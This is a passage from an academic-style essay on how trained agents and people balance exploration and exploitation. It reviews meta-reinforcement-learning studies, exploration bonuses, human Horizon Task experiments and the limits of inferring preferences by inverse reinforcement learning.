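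Selection can also produce a good rule without deliberation. Suppose sellers copy, with small errors, the acceptance level of neighbours who have done better on average. In our example, the average result rises steadily as the acceptance level goes from 0 to 0.8 and then falls, so copying should bring most sellers close to 0.8. If the average result had several peaks, the sellers might all end up at a low one.

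Explaining rules by selection also requires assumptions about behaviour, as Lipman notes of evolutionary models in economics. In this example, the sellers haven't optimised their habit of copying neighbours. Selection favours rules that spread, which may not be the ones that best serve the people who follow them. A rule can also persist after the conditions that made it good have changed. If buyers stop paying more than 0.7, sellers who have inherited the rule of asking 0.8 will never sell.

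A habit that adjusts itself can avoid this. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent doesn't decide how quickly to revise its aspirations, how far to raise them, or how often, and these settings don't have to be optimal. The second result holds for any fixed weighting of old aspirations and past results, as long as both have some weight. It also holds for increases of any fixed size, and for any schedule of increases that never ends but becomes rare enough. If only the long run matters, the regress can stop there harmlessly. But an agent with a limited life also cares how soon it finds the better option. Some settings are faster than others, and working out which would again take time.

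## Does training on reward alone produce agents that explore?

An agent that lacks the resources to search for a good rule may be able to get one from elsewhere. In machine learning, a training program often does the search. *Meta-reinforcement learning* is a two-level form of this. At the outer level, the training program runs a policy on many tasks and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the average total reward. At the inner level, the policy stays fixed, but the agent remembers what has happened in the current task and can change its behaviour in response.

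Suppose we train a player in thousands of casinos. Every casino has Known and its own version of New, whose payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The player makes four plays in each casino. It gets a reward of 1 for each payout and no reward for curiosity or variety. Will it learn to try New?

### What the best trained policy would do

In theory it will, for reasons set out by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. The training program is looking for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

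$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}\mid \pi,\theta],$$

where $\theta$ is a task and $P(\theta)$ is how often it comes up in training. A Bayes-optimal player maximises exactly the same quantity, with $P(\theta)$ as its prior. So if the training program finds the best policy, our player will try New first, stay with it until it fails, and average 2.433 payouts.

The player can learn the odds from training without applying Bayes's rule. New pays on the first play in about 500 of every 1,000 casinos, and in about 333 of those it pays again on the second. A player that has seen New pay once will therefore see it pay again two-thirds of the time, which is the probability Bayes's rule gives.

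Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network trained to predict tosses of biased coins, using 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. In theory, an ideal predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. When they plotted the network's memory states, the pattern closely resembled a diagram of those counts, although nobody had programmed the network to count.

This argument is about the best policy, which training may not find. The network must be able to represent that policy and have enough memory to carry it out. Finding it is also harder when the agent chooses actions than when it only predicts, because nobody already has the best policy to generate examples with. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with random actions and gradually making the ones with higher estimated value more likely. The trainer therefore supplies some random exploration at first,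 even if the finished agent never acts at random.

The result also depends on what we train the player to do. Suppose we show it what an expert who knows New's rate would choose in each casino, and train it to predict those choices. New is the better machine in 40% of casinos, so before the first play the best prediction is a 40% chance that the expert chooses New. If the player draws its own actions from its predictions, it is using Thompson sampling, and averages only 2.325 over four plays. The expert already knows the rates and never has to give up reward to learn them, so a player trained to predict the expert doesn't learn when information is worth the lost reward.

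### Three proposed conditions

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether exploration appears in practice. They retrained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. They call the training objective greedy because it has no bonus for exploring, but in the main version it includes rewards from later episodes, so it isn't greedy in the sense of counting only the next payoff.

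They proposed that such an agent will explore if three conditions hold:

- The same task comes up repeatedly, so that what the agent learns stays useful.
- The agent remembers enough of its past.
- Training gives an action credit for rewards that come much later.

In one test, the agent chose between three machines with unknown payout rates. After each play, there was a 1 in 30 chance that all the rates would change. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best machine, the agent scored 0.704, against 0.614 for Thompson sampling and 0.499 for epsilon-greedy. In the other test, the agent had to cross a grid with hidden holes to reach a goal, and earned more for reaching it faster. Rentschler and Roberts then weakened the conditions one at a time.

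| Version | Three machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Task lasts 3 episodes on average instead of 30 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Task lasts 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens instead of 1,024 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | Not tested |
| No credit for rewards in later episodes | No appreciable fall | 0.408 |

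Rentschler and Roberts conclude that the first two conditions, repetition and memory, are necessary and that the third isn't always. Their evidence for the first two is less direct than it looks, because they measured exploration mainly by reward. If the machines change after every play, no policy can do better than chance on average, however much it explores. An agent without memory would also score about 0 even if it explored constantly, because it couldn't use anything it found. These results are consistent with the theory, which already implied that exploration is worthless without repetition and memory.

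The third result is the surprising one, because an agent that values only the next reward has no reason to explore. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates vary with incidental details of its record, much as if it were drawing them from the range of plausible payouts. Choosing the machine with the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. They call this "pseudo-Thompson Sampling" and acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism theoretically.

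A simpler explanation may also account for some of the exploration. The three machines all look equally good at the start. An agent that maximises only the next reward will leave a machine after poor results, because the untried ones now look better, so it will end up trying several. But it would never try New in a casino that also had Known.

On the grid, giving no credit for later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, so the third condition did matter there. Even the full version was unreliable. It usually covered more of the grid in early episodes than in later ones, but in some trials it kept walking into walls or never found the goal. In others it found a goal by luck and stopped exploring.

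### What language models learn from slot machines

An agent can earn more reward after training and still be worse at exploring in some respects. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 language models to choose between five machines with unknown average rewards. Before each choice, the model received a summary of how often it had tried each machine and the average reward it had received from each, then reasoned in writing and chose one.

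The study compared four kinds of training. The first used the actual payouts as rewards. The second removed the effect of luck by rewarding the model with the true average payout of the machine it chose. The other two used an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In one, the model trained on worked examples from the algorithm, and in the other, it earned a reward each time its choice matched the algorithm's.

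Training lasted 50 plays per set of machines, but the tests lasted 300. Chen and colleagues also counted how often an agent gave up on the best machine, meaning it never chose that machine again from play 50 to the end.

| Player | Average payout, 50 plays | Average payout, 300 plays | Gave up on the best machine by play 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Trained on payouts | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.6% |
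| Trained on the machines' true averages | 0.84 | 1.01 | 3.1% |
| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Always the highest average so far | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25% |

All four training methods raised the average payout, but they also made the model more likely to abandon the best machine. Chen and colleagues describe this as a bias towards early exploitation. The highest rate of abandonment for a trained model, 7.8%, is only five of the 64 test episodes, and the rate for the model trained on payouts is one episode. The increase from before training is consistent across the methods, but the sample is too small to tell us much about the differences between them.

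The model rewarded for matching UCB left a clue to its behaviour in its written explanations, 98% of which used a formula that differed from UCB's only in the bonus. UCB's bonus is $C\sqrt{\ln t / N}$ for a machine that the player has tried $N$ times by play $t$. The model used $C\sqrt{\ln(N+1)/N}$, which doesn't grow while the player tries other machines.

As before, Known gets no bonus and New never pays. We set $C$ to 0.5, as the researchers did. After one loss, a player using the teacher's rule returns to New on plays 5, 18 and 76. Under the model's rule, New's bonus stays at 0.42 after the first loss. That is less than Known's 0.6, so the player never tries New again.

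Chen and colleagues explain why this training might favour such a rule. Late in an episode, UCB has little uncertainty left and nearly always picks the machine with the highest average. A model can therefore match most of UCB's choices by doing the same, without learning when UCB explores. This problem comes from rewarding imitation one play at a time, not from rewarding total payouts.

Abandoning the best machine also isn't always a mistake, because a Bayes-optimal player with a limited horizon sometimes does it, and these models trained on only 50 plays at a time. To show that a model explores too little for its own objective, we'd need to compare it with the best policy for 50 plays. The comparison with UCB gives a partial answer. Over 50 plays, the model trained on payouts averaged 0.81, while UCB averaged 0.91 with the same information, so training had probably not found the best policy.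 A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, hardly improved when Chen and colleagues trained it on the machines' true averages, though it could learn from the teacher.

The last row of the table is also relevant to Rentschler and Roberts's third condition. Over the first 50 plays, a player that always chose the option with the highest average so far matched UCB and easily beat Thompson sampling. So a good score over a short run, even one above Thompson sampling's, isn't strong evidence that an agent is exploring.

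### When exploring costs reward first

Training on total reward can fail completely when the agent has to give up a safe reward to explore. In their 2024 conference paper *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune identified two features that together cause this: exploring lowers reward at first, and it raises total reward only if the agent then reliably uses what it finds.

A half-trained player shows how this happens. Suppose it tries New on the first of four plays. With probability $r$ it makes the best use of the result, and otherwise it tosses a coin before each of the three remaining plays. It averages

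$$2.433\,r + 2.15\,(1-r).$$

Always playing Known gives 2.4, so trying New raises the average only if $r$ is above about 0.88. Below that, training teaches the player to avoid New. Once it has stopped trying New, it gets no practice at using the results, and $r$ never improves.

The training program behaves like Elster's hill-climber. The policy that earns the most reward explores well and then uses the information, but most of the small changes towards that policy lower the reward.

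Norman and Clune tested this with a set of machines. One safe machine always gave a reward of 0.5, while the others averaged 0 across the training tasks, though some gave much more. Over 100 plays, RL², an established method that trains a single policy on total reward, earned an average of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In four of RL²'s five training runs, the agent learned to choose only the safe machine and earned exactly 50. RL² did well when the safe machine's reward was lowered from 0.5 to 0, so that trying the others no longer reduced expected reward.

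The same thing happened in more complicated settings. In one, the agent moved through mazes where it could see the treasures, but most were traps, and it couldn't tell which until it reached them. Agents trained with RL² and another method, VariBAD, learned to spin on the spot, which earned 0 every time, while perfect play would have averaged at most 0.64.

Norman and Clune's solution is to train two policies. One tries to get as much reward as possible in the current episode, using what earlier episodes have revealed. The other is rewarded only for how much its discoveries improve the first policy's next attempt. After training, they try different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

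This method, First-Explore, earned 127.7 with the safe machine and 0.47 in the maze. On the machines, it earned close to nothing for about the first ten plays and close to the maximum after that. Only the choice of when to switch between its two policies directly maximises the total reward. Norman and Clune warn that the exploring policy does not take bad consequences into account, so a robot cook that used it might try dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen.

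These results don't contradict Rentschler and Roberts's. Their test had three machines and no safe alternative, so the agent risked little by trying an unfamiliar one. Rentschler and Roberts also trained the agent on records of random actions, so its early failures couldn't stop it from seeing what exploration might reveal.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models that search for information. The model answers a question, writes a reflection on its attempt, and tries again with access to its earlier attempts. Training credits each attempt with the success of later ones. The researchers report relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% over earlier methods. They can also give some early attempts no reward of their own, so that the model learns to use them to gather information, and found that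 this helped on a dataset that required longer searches. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the overall gain came from better exploration, because the model also learned to reflect on its answers.

### Rewarding the best of several tries

Another approach keeps reward as the only ingredient but changes how the objective combines it. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, start from the observation that exploration is useful only if the agent will face a similar choice again. Their objective, ReMax, imagines that the agent draws $M$ actions from its policy and keeps the best:

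$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{A_1,\dots,A_M\sim\pi}\big[\max_m \mu_{A_m}\big]\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ lists the true values of the actions, and the outer average is over the agent's beliefs about them. When $M=1$, the expression is ordinary expected reward, so a fixed choice is optimal.

In their simplest example, one of two machines is worth 1 and the other 0. The agent thinks there is a 75% chance that the second machine is the good one. With one draw it should always choose the second machine. With two, the score for choosing the second machine with probability $p$ is

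$$0.75\,[1-(1-p)^2] + 0.25\,[1-p^2],$$

which is highest at $p=0.75$. The agent matches its probabilities, like the football captain, but here it is right to. Its score is 0.8125 instead of 0.75. With three draws, the best $p$ falls to about 0.63.

The randomness is useful only because every draw comes from the same policy. An agent that could coordinate its two draws would try each machine once and be certain to find the good one. ReMax doesn't allow this coordination, much as the absent-minded driver couldn't plan to do different things at the two exits.

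Under the objective with $M=2$, a player who chooses New over Known with probability $q$ scores $0.6 + 0.16q - 0.26q^2$, so the best $q$ is about 31%. If the player knows that New pays exactly half the time, the score is $0.6 - 0.1q^2$ and the best $q$ is 0. The entropy bonus in the earlier example gave New a probability of 27% in both cases, so unlike ReMax, it doesn't respond to uncertainty about how often New pays.

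But ReMax only approximates the value of information. It gives New the same 31% chance of being chosen on the first of four plays, when the player should certainly try it, as on the last, when the player certainly shouldn't. This is because ReMax uses the number of draws to represent the remaining plays, and that number stays fixed as the plays run out.

In simulations with ten machines and 1,000 plays, Nishimori and colleagues found that ReMax had about as much regret as Thompson sampling and UCB, and less than a softmax rule. They then built ReMax into PPO, a standard training method, and tested it on more complicated games. An agent can't replay the same moment of a game several times, so they used the program's estimates of each action's value. They also allowed $M$ to be a fraction.

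One of the games was Craftax, in which an agent has to survive and plan in a large world. With $M=1.2$, ReMax earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, averaged over five training runs. Plain PPO earned 9.31%, and a version with an entropy bonus earned 11.85%. ReMax therefore matched PPO with the bonus without using one, but $M$ still had to be tuned, since ReMax earned only 10.79% with $M=1.4$.

It isn't clear that the agents in these games were gathering information. Nishimori and colleagues say the behaviour looked more like ordinary random variation than planned exploration, though they suspect both may have helped. ReMax has a second effect that could explain this. When one machine is certainly worth 1 and another 0, the score is $1-(1-p)^M$, which is highest at $p=1$ for every $M$. A larger $M$ makes the curve flatter near the top, so training approaches a fixed choice more slowly. At $p=0.9$,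 the slope is 1 for $M=1$ but 0.2 for $M=2$.

In a set of simpler games, the researchers sampled the agent's actions during training, where the randomness was useful, but had the finished agent always take the most probable action when they tested it.

### Bonuses that help the trainer

Programmers often add exploration bonuses for the same reason. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) analyses such bonuses as aids to numerical optimisation in policy-gradient training. In this kind of training, a program estimates which small changes to a policy would increase its reward and makes those changes. This training can go wrong in two ways that a bonus might fix.

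First, the training program may settle on a policy that earns more than similar policies but is not the best overall. In one example, a car starts on the higher of two valley floors and earns more reward on the lower one, which is beyond a ridge. The policy has only two adjustable numbers, so the researchers could map the reward for every combination. The map has two peaks, with rewards of 71.8 and 62.2, and a program that starts with numbers near the lower peak will stop there.

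They then added bonuses of different sizes for visiting varied positions or taking varied actions, and recorded how much ordinary reward the policy at each remaining peak would earn.

| Bonus | Weight | Highest peak | Other peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Varied positions | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Varied positions | 0.1 | 71.7 | None |
| Varied positions | 1 | 68.6 | None |
| Varied actions | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
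| Varied actions | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Varied actions | 0.5 | 64.1 | None |

At a weight of 0.1, the bonus for varied positions removes the lower peak with almost no loss of reward. The bonus for varied actions removes it only at a weight where the best policy gets a reward of 64.1, little more than the reward at that peak. So a trainer needs to choose the right kind of bonus as well as the right weight, and may do best to reduce the weight as training goes on.

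The second problem is that the program may be unable to tell which change to the policy would increase the reward. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of 15 tiles and gets a reward only at the far right. Its policy is a single probability of trying to go right at each step. The expected reward has one peak, where the agent always tries to go right, so there is no lower peak to get stuck on. But Bolland and colleagues' program estimates the slope from eight attempts of 100 steps each. If the agent usually goes left, probably none of the attempts will reach the end, and the estimated slope will then be zero.

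A bonus for variety gives the program something to measure even when no attempt succeeds. It leads the program towards policies that move right more often, which sometimes reach the reward. In this example, the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

An entropy bonus can therefore mean two different things. If it is treated as part of the agent's own objective, it represents a permanent preference for variety. But a trainer can also use it just to help a program find a policy that earns a lot of ordinary reward. In that case it would be a mistake to infer the finished agent's preferences from the training objective, especially if the trainer removed the bonus during training.

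These examples are deliberately small, with one or two adjustable numbers in each policy, so the researchers could calculate the effect of a bonus. For a large network, a trainer usually has to find a suitable bonus by experiment.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to keep an unusual objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that reinforcement learning normally takes rewards as given. The measure of success is set by the designer for a program, or by natural selection for an animal, and the reward that best serves that measure may differ from the measure itself.

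This is the optimal reward problem, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out in 2010 from an evolutionary perspective. We can write it as

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\mid \text{the agent pursues } r\big],$$

where $F$ is the designer's measure of success, $h$ is the agent's history and $r$ is the reward that the designer gives it. If the agent could always find and follow the best policy, the designer could do no better than to use $F$ itself as the reward. A different reward can help when the agent has limits.

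Suppose a designer wants as many payouts as possible from four plays but can only build a player that looks one play ahead. If the player's reward is the payout alone, it always chooses Known and averages 2.4 payouts. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.15 for the first play of New, that play is worth 0.65, so the player tries it. The player stays with New if it pays out, since New then averages 0.67, and goes back to Known if it doesn't. Although its reward includes a bonus that the designer doesn't value, this player averages 2.433 payouts, the most that any player could.

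The right bonus depends on both the task and the agent's limits. With only two plays, the same bonus would lower the player's average from 1.2 to 1.133. A player that could plan all four plays wouldn't need a bonus.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* calls choosing such rewards a "meta-optimization problem". Someone has to solve that problem, so this approach doesn't avoid the regress over deciding how to decide. The approach may still be worthwhile, because a designer can spend a long time finding a reward that the agent then uses on many tasks.

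If evolution has solved problems of this kind, an animal's curiosity could be as much a part of its reward as its hunger. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that there is no sharp line between "intrinsic" rewards, such as satisfying curiosity, and "extrinsic" ones, such as food. But a liking for novelty that was useful on average will still sometimes lead an animal to waste time or put itself in danger.

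### Where the optimising takes place

In these examples, different parts of the system maximise different things, and the source of the exploration varies with them.

| Case | What training or design aims to maximise | Source of the finished agent's exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Training on total reward | Average total over the training tasks | Information that helps later in the task |
| First-Explore | Total reward, when choosing the time to switch | A separate policy that earns nothing for its own payouts |
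| ReMax | The expected best of $M$ draws | Uncertainty about which action is best |
| Temporary bonus | Ordinary reward, with help from the bonus | None from the bonus, once the trainer removes it |
| Optimal reward | The designer's measure of success | A bonus that the agent itself pursues |

The first case comes closest to a global optimiser with an ordinary utility function, but the optimising happens during training, across thousands of casinos, before the player enters the one we are watching. The trained player might work out the value of information at each step, or it might just follow the rule "play New until it fails, then play Known". Both methods would produce the same behaviour over those four plays, so training would not favour either.

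An agent trained to maximise something doesn't necessarily maximise it. The four RL² agents that chose only the safe machine were trained to earn the highest total over 100 plays, yet they earned 50 when a different policy could earn over 120. They behave this way because training got stuck at a local optimum. We could invent an objective for which their behaviour is optimal, such as maximising the payoff on the next play alone, but nobody gave them that objective.

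## How can an observer tell exploration from noise and from unusual tastes?

Suppose a player in a casino puts a coin into New. If the player is a computer program, we may be able to look up what its designers trained it to maximise. With a person or an animal, we usually have only the behaviour, and the same play could come from a plan, a taste or a mistake. To tell these apart, an observer has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

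### Four players who choose New

Suppose four players share our original beliefs about the two machines:

- One plans ahead and wants only payouts.
- One likes novelty, and gets a bonus worth 0.15 of a payout the first time they play New.
- One makes errors. They try to pick the machine with the higher average, but random errors make their choices follow the softmax rule with a weight of 0.1.
- One likes mixing, and has an entropy bonus with the same weight.

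The table gives the chance that each player starts with New. The last column shows how much each player would gain on a single play from a button that always picks the machine with the higher average payout.

| Player | One play | Four plays | Four plays, New known to pay half the time | Gain from the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Likes novelty | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.05 |
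| Makes errors | 27% | 27% | 27% | 0.027 |
| Likes mixing | 27% | 27% | 27% | −0.031 |

In an ordinary four-play game, the player who plans ahead and the player who likes novelty behave identically. Both try New, stay with it until it fails, and then switch to Known. An observer couldn't tell them apart by watching any number of these games, but could by cutting the game to one play or by telling the player what New pays. Showing the player New's results whether or not they play it would also work, because they would no longer need to play New to learn about it.

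The player who makes errors and the player who likes mixing differ only in what they think of the button. Both choose New more often when its average payoff is close to Known's. If Known paid 0.52 instead of 0.6, they would choose New 45% of the time, and if it paid 0.9, only 2% of the time. A player whose finger sometimes slips would choose New equally often in both cases.

Real players may have several of these reasons at once, which makes the effect of the horizon harder to interpret. Suppose a player plans ahead but makes errors of a constant size when comparing the total value of starting with each machine. The chance that they start with New is 27% with one play left, 34% with two, 46% with three and 58% with four. The chance rises only because the values change, although an observer might think that the player becomes more erratic when exploration is useful. To find out whether the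 errors grow, we need a choice in which both machines are equally informative.

### Changing the number of plays

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) used an experiment, now known as the Horizon Task, that provides such a choice. Participants play many short games, each with two new slot machines. They are told which machine to play for the first four plays, and then have either one free choice or six. The analysis uses only the first free choice.

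The instructed plays control what the participant knows about each machine. When people choose freely, they mostly play the machine that seems better, so they also learn more about it, and an observer can't easily separate the effects of payouts and familiarity. The instructed plays include one machine once and the other three times in the "unequal" games, and each machine twice in the "equal" games.

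This gives two measures of exploration, both comparing games with six free choices to games with one. *Directed exploration* is the increase in how often people choose the less familiar machine in unequal games. *Random exploration* is the increase in how often they choose the machine with the lower average so far in equal games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses the games with one free choice as a baseline for each person's general attitude to uncertainty and usual variability. A constant liking for novelty or a constant error rate would therefore cancel out.

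Wilson and colleagues found that both measures were positive and concluded that people can use information seeking and variability to explore. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found the same pattern in 65 students at the University of Arizona. They had tested 80 but excluded 15 whose choice of machine was no better than chance by the end of the longer games. Including those students didn't change the main results.

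We'd expect people who plan ahead to show this increase in directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* supports this interpretation, because the value of information depends on how much a person cares about later rewards. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* used magnetic brain stimulation and also found a difference between directed and random exploration.

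Random exploration is harder to explain, because none of our four players would show it. In an equal game, both machines offer about the same amount of information, so a player who plans ahead should choose the one with the higher average. People may be making their choices more random on purpose, because this takes less thought than working out how valuable the information is. But a game with six choices is also harder to think about, as Wang and Wilson note, so people may just make bigger errors in it.

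### Giving people the same choice twice

A choice that looks random may have a cause the observer missed. In Wang and Wilson's example, someone avoids a favourite restaurant because an ex-partner has just gone in. An observer who didn't know about the ex-partner would attribute the choice to noise.

To look for hidden causes of this kind, Wang and Wilson secretly gave people each game twice, several minutes apart, with the same instructed plays and the same payouts. If something in the game determined a person's choice, they would choose the same machine both times. If they chose the worse-looking machine at random with probability $p$, their two choices would differ with probability

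$$2p(1-p).$$

For our player who makes errors and chooses New 27% of the time, this is 39%.

The students' choices differed, but less often than pure randomness would predict. Wang and Wilson estimated that features of the games accounted for about 14% of the variability, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. This estimate is probably too low, because their method recovered only about 68% of the size of such effects in simulated players. If the same bias affected the real data, the share would be closer to a quarter.

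That leaves up to 86% of the variability, which may not all be random. Some of it could depend on where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or what they remembered from earlier games. An observer studying a computer program, such as a language model, could run a stricter test by restoring the program to the same state and changing only its random numbers.

Both kinds of noise grew by about the same proportion in the longer games. Wang and Wilson suggest a simple explanation, based on a model in which a person chooses the right-hand machine when

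$$\beta\,\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b + n_{\text{det}} + n_{\text{ran}} > 0.$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the difference between the average payouts seen so far, $\Delta I$ indicates which machine is less familiar, and $b$ is a preference for one side. The last two terms are the noise that repeats when the same game is repeated and the noise that doesn't. Dividing everything by $\beta$ doesn't change which machine the person chooses. So if people give payouts half as much weight in longer games, both kinds of noise will appear to have doubled.

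People may therefore explore by paying less attention to past payouts, without generating any extra randomness. Response times provide some support for this. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) fitted a model to both choices and response times. They attributed most of the extra variability to a weaker signal from the payouts relative to the noise, and little of it to people deciding with less evidence.

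### When the noise is in the learning

People can also make errors when they update their estimates. Suppose New has paid once and failed once, so its average is 0.5, but the player miscalculates it as 0.65 and picks New because it seems to pay more than Known. An observer who calculates the average correctly will classify this as exploration, or as a slip in choosing, although the player is being greedy.

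Studies modelling this kind of error suggest it could account for most of people's non-greedy choices in some slot-machine games. The review *Noise in Cognition* describes a similar result from a task in which people combined several clues to make a prediction. Errors in combining the clues explained almost all the gap between people's answers and the ideal ones.

Learning errors should cause runs of mistakes, because a wrong estimate lasts until the player corrects it, whereas a slip in choosing affects only one play. The two kinds of error can also change in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* found that people chose more variably but learned more precisely in one of its three conditions than in the other two, which would be hard to explain with a single source of noise.

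Asking a person the same question twice doesn't separate learning errors from deliberate randomness, because they may miscalculate differently each time. Much of Wang and Wilson's 86% could come from these miscalculations.

The player's next choice may help an observer tell exploration from noise. Someone who tries New for information should be more likely to stay with it if the result is good, whereas someone who pressed the wrong button may ignore the result. *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning* notes that when researchers fit models of exploration to behaviour, the subjects seem to learn less from their deviations than they could, which suggests that some of those deviations weren't exploration. But researchers can include exploration in the models in almost unlimited ways, and the theory offers no principled way to decide how much to include.

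### Do people have stable tastes for exploring?

If people play New because they have unusual tastes, those tastes should last and show up in other games. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz tested 236 people on the Horizon Task and two other slot-machine games, and retested 175 of them six weeks later (*Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, 2025).

On a scale where 1 means that people kept the same relative positions, directed exploration in the Horizon Task scored 0.30, and the change in how closely people's choices followed the payouts scored only 0.11. The corresponding measures in the other two games scored about 0.5. A person's directed exploration in one game also only weakly predicted their directed exploration in another, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.39. Even after Witte and colleagues combined the games to get better measures, they found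 no significant link between those measures and how much people said they liked exploring.

These results don't show that people have no lasting tastes. Each Horizon Task measure is the difference between two scores, so it combines the errors in both. This version also had half as many rounds as the original and didn't display earlier payouts. But an observer who tried to work out one person's utility function from one such game would mostly be measuring something other than their lasting tastes. Part of that seems to be memory, since people with better working memory tended to follow the payouts more closely.

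Witte and colleagues also question whether people seek out uncertainty at all. Directed exploration increased with the number of free choices in both sessions. But in the longer games alone, people showed a slight preference for the less familiar machine in the first session and no clear preference in the second. They had avoided that machine in the short games, and avoided it less in the long ones.

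Someone who plans ahead can avoid unfamiliar machines in general and still try them more often when more choices remain. A person who dislikes uncertainty but values information would do this, because the dislike stays constant while the value of the information grows with the number of choices left. So we can't infer a liking for the unknown from directed exploration, or indifference to information from a general tendency to avoid unfamiliar machines.

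Some versions of the task give people little reason to explore. In the long games that Witte and colleagues used, trying the less familiar machine first never changed which machine looked better. In a set of games from another study, it changed this in 12.5% of the relevant rounds. People's choices in a game with four machines, whose average payouts drifted over 200 plays, are a stronger sign of poor planning. People tended to avoid the machines they were uncertain about, even though they would have earned more by seeking them out.

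### Goals and errors that cancel out

All these tests assume a short list of possible players, each of whom would rather have a payout than nothing. Mindermann and Armstrong's 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examines what an observer can infer without such assumptions. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a program to estimate an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

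"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent as a reward function plus a procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The procedure includes all the agent's errors and biases. The paper also assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching for longer can't help.

Suppose a player gets one play in each of many casinos and always chooses the machine with the higher average payout. All of these descriptions fit:

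- The player wants payouts and chooses the best option.
- The player wants nothing, and just follows a rule that happens to pick those machines.
- The player gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever this player does, and chooses the highest reward. (This is the indicator utility applied to one action at a time.)
- The player gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever this player does, and chooses the lowest reward.
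- The player hates payouts, but always chooses the option that is worst by their own standards.

Any reward function fits any policy if we pair it with a procedure that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. This differs from the more familiar problem that several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in many environments. An agent who hates payouts and gets every choice backwards will behave in every environment like one who likes payouts and chooses well. Our button doesn't help either, because the first agent would also get the decision about the button backwards.

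We might hope to rule out the odd descriptions by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue as follows:

1. Any description that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. "Wants nothing and follows this policy" is only slightly longer than the policy. The same goes for the two descriptions that reward the player, or penalise them, for following it.
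3. These descriptions are therefore close to the simplest possible.
4. To turn a sensible description into its opposite, we only have to reverse the reward and reverse the procedure, which takes very little extra code.

A small difference in length could still matter, because under the usual formal version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves a description's prior probability. Ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. This might well favour "wants payouts and chooses the best option" for our slot-machine player. But a difference of a few bits can depend on the choice of programming language, and Mindermann and Armstrong's result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define.

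Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the sensible description of human beings is at a serious disadvantage. It has to specify every bias and its size, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. One of their examples is Allais's lotteries, where people give different answers about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. They present this part of their case as a conjecture, which seems right because nobody has precisely defined a sensible description.

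Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about an agent's goals or errors that we can't infer from its behaviour. To interpret how people play slot machines, it may be enough to assume that players don't hate payouts. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share such assumptions, because they judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree.

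### Mistaking a learner for someone who knows

Observers using inverse reinforcement learning often assume that the agent is "noisily rational", meaning that it follows the softmax rule. If they also assume that the agent has finished learning, they may infer preferences that it doesn't have.

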